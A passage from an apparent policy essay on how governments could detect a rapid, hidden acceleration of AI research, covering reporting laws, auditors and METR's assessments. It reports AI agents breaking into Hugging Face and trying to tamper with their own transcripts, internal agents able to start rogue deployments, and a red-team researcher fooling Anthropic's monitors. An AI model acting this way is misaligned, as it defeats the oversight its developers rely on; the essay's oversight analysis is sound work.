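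The timing above assumes a gradual start. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to make software progress about eight times as fast almost immediately. In that case, alarms set at two and four times the old pace would go off together. Toner and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to detect an extreme explosion in advance, or to rule one out. Some triggers should therefore depend on signs that come before the speed-up, such as AI matching mixed teams on research tasks, or a decision to let agents start large training runs by themselves.

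Early triggers will sometimes raise false alarms, and halting a company's research over one would be very expensive. False alarms would be easier to accept if the first alarm only required the company to report weekly instead of quarterly and let someone check the numbers. A pause could wait until a second indicator, which the company measures in a different way, also goes off.

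## What companies must report and who may look inside

An AI company could find that its research had become ten times as fast and have no legal duty to tell anyone. California, New York and the European Union have rules on AI systems that a company uses only internally, but these cover dangerous accidents and misuse rather than the pace of research. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the automation of AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

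| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments | General safety framework, plus a detailed report on any model that counts as being on the market |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
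| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | When the company judges that something material has changed |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on the incident |
| Required measure of research speed | None | None | None |

### California

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of such models. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

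This law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The AI must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Faster research is not on the list, so a company that had automated nearly all of its research would only have to summarise its view of how likely such an incident is, using a method of its choice.

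Both of the law's size limits could also exclude the systems that matter most in an intelligence explosion. By Anthropic's count, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute to train than the legal limit. If that count includes reinforcement learning, as the law's does, those models do not legally count as frontier models in California, however capable they are. Better software would make this problem worse, because after a 500-fold gain in training efficiency, a company could match a model at the legal limit with 2 × 10²³ calculations. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

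A startup without customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, could stay below the $500 million revenue limit however powerful its internal models became. If it trained a frontier model, it would still have to report serious incidents, but not its assessments of internal use. The law's civil penalties would not apply to it, because they cover only large developers.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they physically hurt no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The break-in would therefore count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Chan and colleagues note that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so the break-in arguably meets this test, but OpenAI would make the initial judgement.

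SB 53 also forbids companies to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An engineer who noticed that pretraining was improving unusually fast would probably not qualify. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but a sudden jump in research speed isn't illegal.

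The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, bringing it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same size limits and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, so it also does not cover research speed. It has no whistleblower section.

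New York's law is stronger than California's in other respects. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A company also needs the state's agreement to report less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to notify the state of its schedule.

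The most useful difference is that New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could ask companies for the share of their research that AI leads, or for a breakdown of their compute, without waiting for a new law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November and that the attorney general had set up a special unit to enforce the act.

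California is also moving beyond disclosure. In September, after alarm over AI systems that had gone out of control, its governor ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Two months later, the state published its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

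When several states collect confidential reports, each might see only some of the relevant information. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that the states exchange reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act can be read as covering internal use or as excluding it. Pistillo (2025) assesses the arguments for both readings in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Kwon and Casper (2026) draw on that analysis in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and think the act probably covers most internal systems.

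The act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, including "for own use", which seems to cover a company's own agents. For general-purpose models, the act refers only to placing them on the market. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the act, treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. A company normally does this when it gives an internal model tools and access to its computers.

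The act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and research or testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should cover AI that a company already uses to develop commercial products. Their reading is sensible, but no court has tested it, and it relies on a recital. Recitals guide courts but are not binding by themselves, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

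How much regulators learn depends on whether using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. Under the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, a developer must write a detailed report on the capabilities and risks of each of its most powerful models when it places the model on the market. If internal use counts, the developer must also write one for models it uses only internally. Otherwise, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

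The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, postponing some of the rules on high-risk systems and giving the AI Office new enforcement powers. The office will learn little about a secret research system through those powers if the act turns out not to cover it.

### Why a summary every three months isn't enough

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in these rules and in a proposed federal law. The rules often don't make clear which internal systems they cover, companies assess systems at fixed points even though the systems keep changing, and regulators can't check what companies tell them.

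California and New York require companies to have a procedure for reviewing risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how much compute it uses or how much the company depends on it. A research model can gradually go from experiment to essential tool, with no clear day when deployment begins.

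Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it might be far more capable, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it has nothing to disclose until the next summary. An intelligence explosion would greatly widen the gap between what the company has disclosed and what the system can do.

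The summary doesn't have to include test results, methods or logs, so a regulator has little to check, and neither state requires independent verification. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a company could comply with SB 53 while openly doing almost nothing about the risks. ARI preferred an earlier version of New York's law, which required reasonable safety measures, but the final version follows California's approach.

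A right to demand more information doesn't help if regulators don't know what to ask for. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and even the models themselves. But the department might never send a request to a company that hasn't released its best model. New York's register will show officials which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have.

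### Three ways to see more

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report the same set of measurements to governments and outside auditors. The reports would cover how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, what limits progress, and who decides to give internal systems more freedom. Reporting is the easiest of their proposals to adopt because companies already collect much of the information. Using the same measurements would also let officials compare companies. But a company could report false figures or define its terms to suit itself, so someone would have to check its reports.

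A stronger measure is to have independent evaluators test each system before the company uses it internally. This would reveal new abilities before the system began to work on its successor. It would also slow the feedback loop. A two-week test would lengthen each round by about 15% if the company produced a new model every 13 weeks, and would double its length if the company produced one every two weeks.

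Since internal deployment has no clear beginning, the rule would need a trigger that is hard to dispute. Kwon and Casper suggest applying the requirements to a developer once its model has used a set amount of compute for internal work. A regulator could check the amount of compute more easily than whether use was extensive. But the threshold would need regular updates, because a model that became ten times as efficient could do ten times as much research before reaching it.

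The most thorough option is to place auditors inside the company permanently, which would make a jump much harder to hide. Chan and colleagues point to two American regulators as models, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Nuclear inspectors work at the power plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in. An auditor at an AI company could compare the official figures with the compute logs, interview randomly chosen researchers and notice when agents received new permissions.

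An auditor checks whether the company's account is true, while a supervisor can also require changes. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and cite *Frontier AI auditing* (2026), in which Miles Brundage and colleagues propose outside audits of safety and security at the leading companies. An auditor is enough to detect an intelligence explosion, but responding to one would take someone with more authority.

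The comparison with nuclear power is limited because reactor inspectors know what normal operation looks like, while nobody has agreed on a safe rate of AI progress or a safe level of automation. Resident auditors could start by recording what is normal at each company, which would make later changes easier to recognise.

### What METR saw at four companies

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, an outside assessment of several AI companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how their staff used those models. The assessment covered February and March.

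METR investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It tested the models on benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and studied incidents that the companies had reported to it privately. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

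For part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. Those systems can read a model's written reasoning, and they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. A quarterly summary probably wouldn't contain a finding like this, because it came from attacking the monitors rather than asking the company how good they were.

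The exercise also assessed whole companies over time, instead of one model at its release. METR thinks this is a much more promising way to assess the risk that AI will act against its developers' wishes. It is also suited to detecting secret acceleration, because an evaluator who returns regularly can see what has changed even if the company has released nothing.

But METR depended on what the companies chose to provide, including their statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. It also had no legal right of access. Its later assessment of Anthropic's research speed went deeper, but the company redacted much of the evidence before publication. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes what developers should share regularly, including evidence of how much automation is speeding up their progress. Anthropic's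 plan for slowing AI development would have outside evaluators work inside the companies. This could make such access routine if the evaluators were able to choose what to examine.

### Secrets, independence and cost

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. An inspector who understood why research had sped up would know things worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a leak could help other companies speed up too. Kwon and Casper agree but point out that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already give regulators confidential information. An inspector can also read logs on the company's premises without taking away code or models. Some risk will always remain, but it is a better reason to handle the information carefully than to keep regulators out. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can see sensitive evidence without publishing it.

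Inspectors could also become too close to the companies they watch. They would depend on staff for explanations, and some might hope to work there later. Even METR, which takes no payment, needs the companies' permission to return. A legal right of access would remove the need for permission, and rotating inspectors regularly would make friendships less of a problem. Funding could follow New York's law, under which large developers pay the costs of the state's AI office but don't choose its staff.

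Governments might abuse the information or powers they gain. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. A government could also use inspections to learn about military uses of AI before anyone else. These dangers are greatest when the same officials have full access to companies and can halt any research. They would be smaller if auditors carried out the inspections and a separate body decided on pauses, with a right of appeal. Sending the reports to several institutions would also help, because no single office would control the information.

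Cost is the weakest objection to outside assessments. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 27 weeks of one person's work. Doing the same at five companies every quarter would take about a dozen full-time staff. Even at $1 million a year each, they would cost less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue. Secure offices, computing and company employees' time would add to the cost. It is harder to find enough people who understand the research and don't already work for one of the companies.

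### Companies and countries outside the rules

Rules that cover only some developers could push secret research elsewhere. New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a company that built and used its best model elsewhere would not have to report it there. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest requirements to companies whose AI is among the most capable at research, or exceeds some threshold of research ability. This would cover a company with no customers, which a revenue threshold would miss, but officials would first have to find out how capable the company's AI was.

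A federal law could close the gaps between state laws or remove the protections those laws provide. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that the bill would override some state laws and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Without licences or some other control, a company might choose an evaluator who asked few questions. If the bill also overrode the reporting rules in California and New York, the public could have less protection against a hidden jump. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

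International agreements are weaker still. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. An acceleration in AI research might not require an alert if it caused no accident. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

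Inspections could put a country's companies at a disadvantage if they caused delays that foreign rivals didn't face. Reporting alone would cause little delay, so a country can require it without waiting for others. But with limits on speed, each side would want evidence that the other was complying. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them. Chan and colleagues also suggest that countries share incident reports and agree on which early warning signs to disclose. Governments that already collected such information at home could share it.
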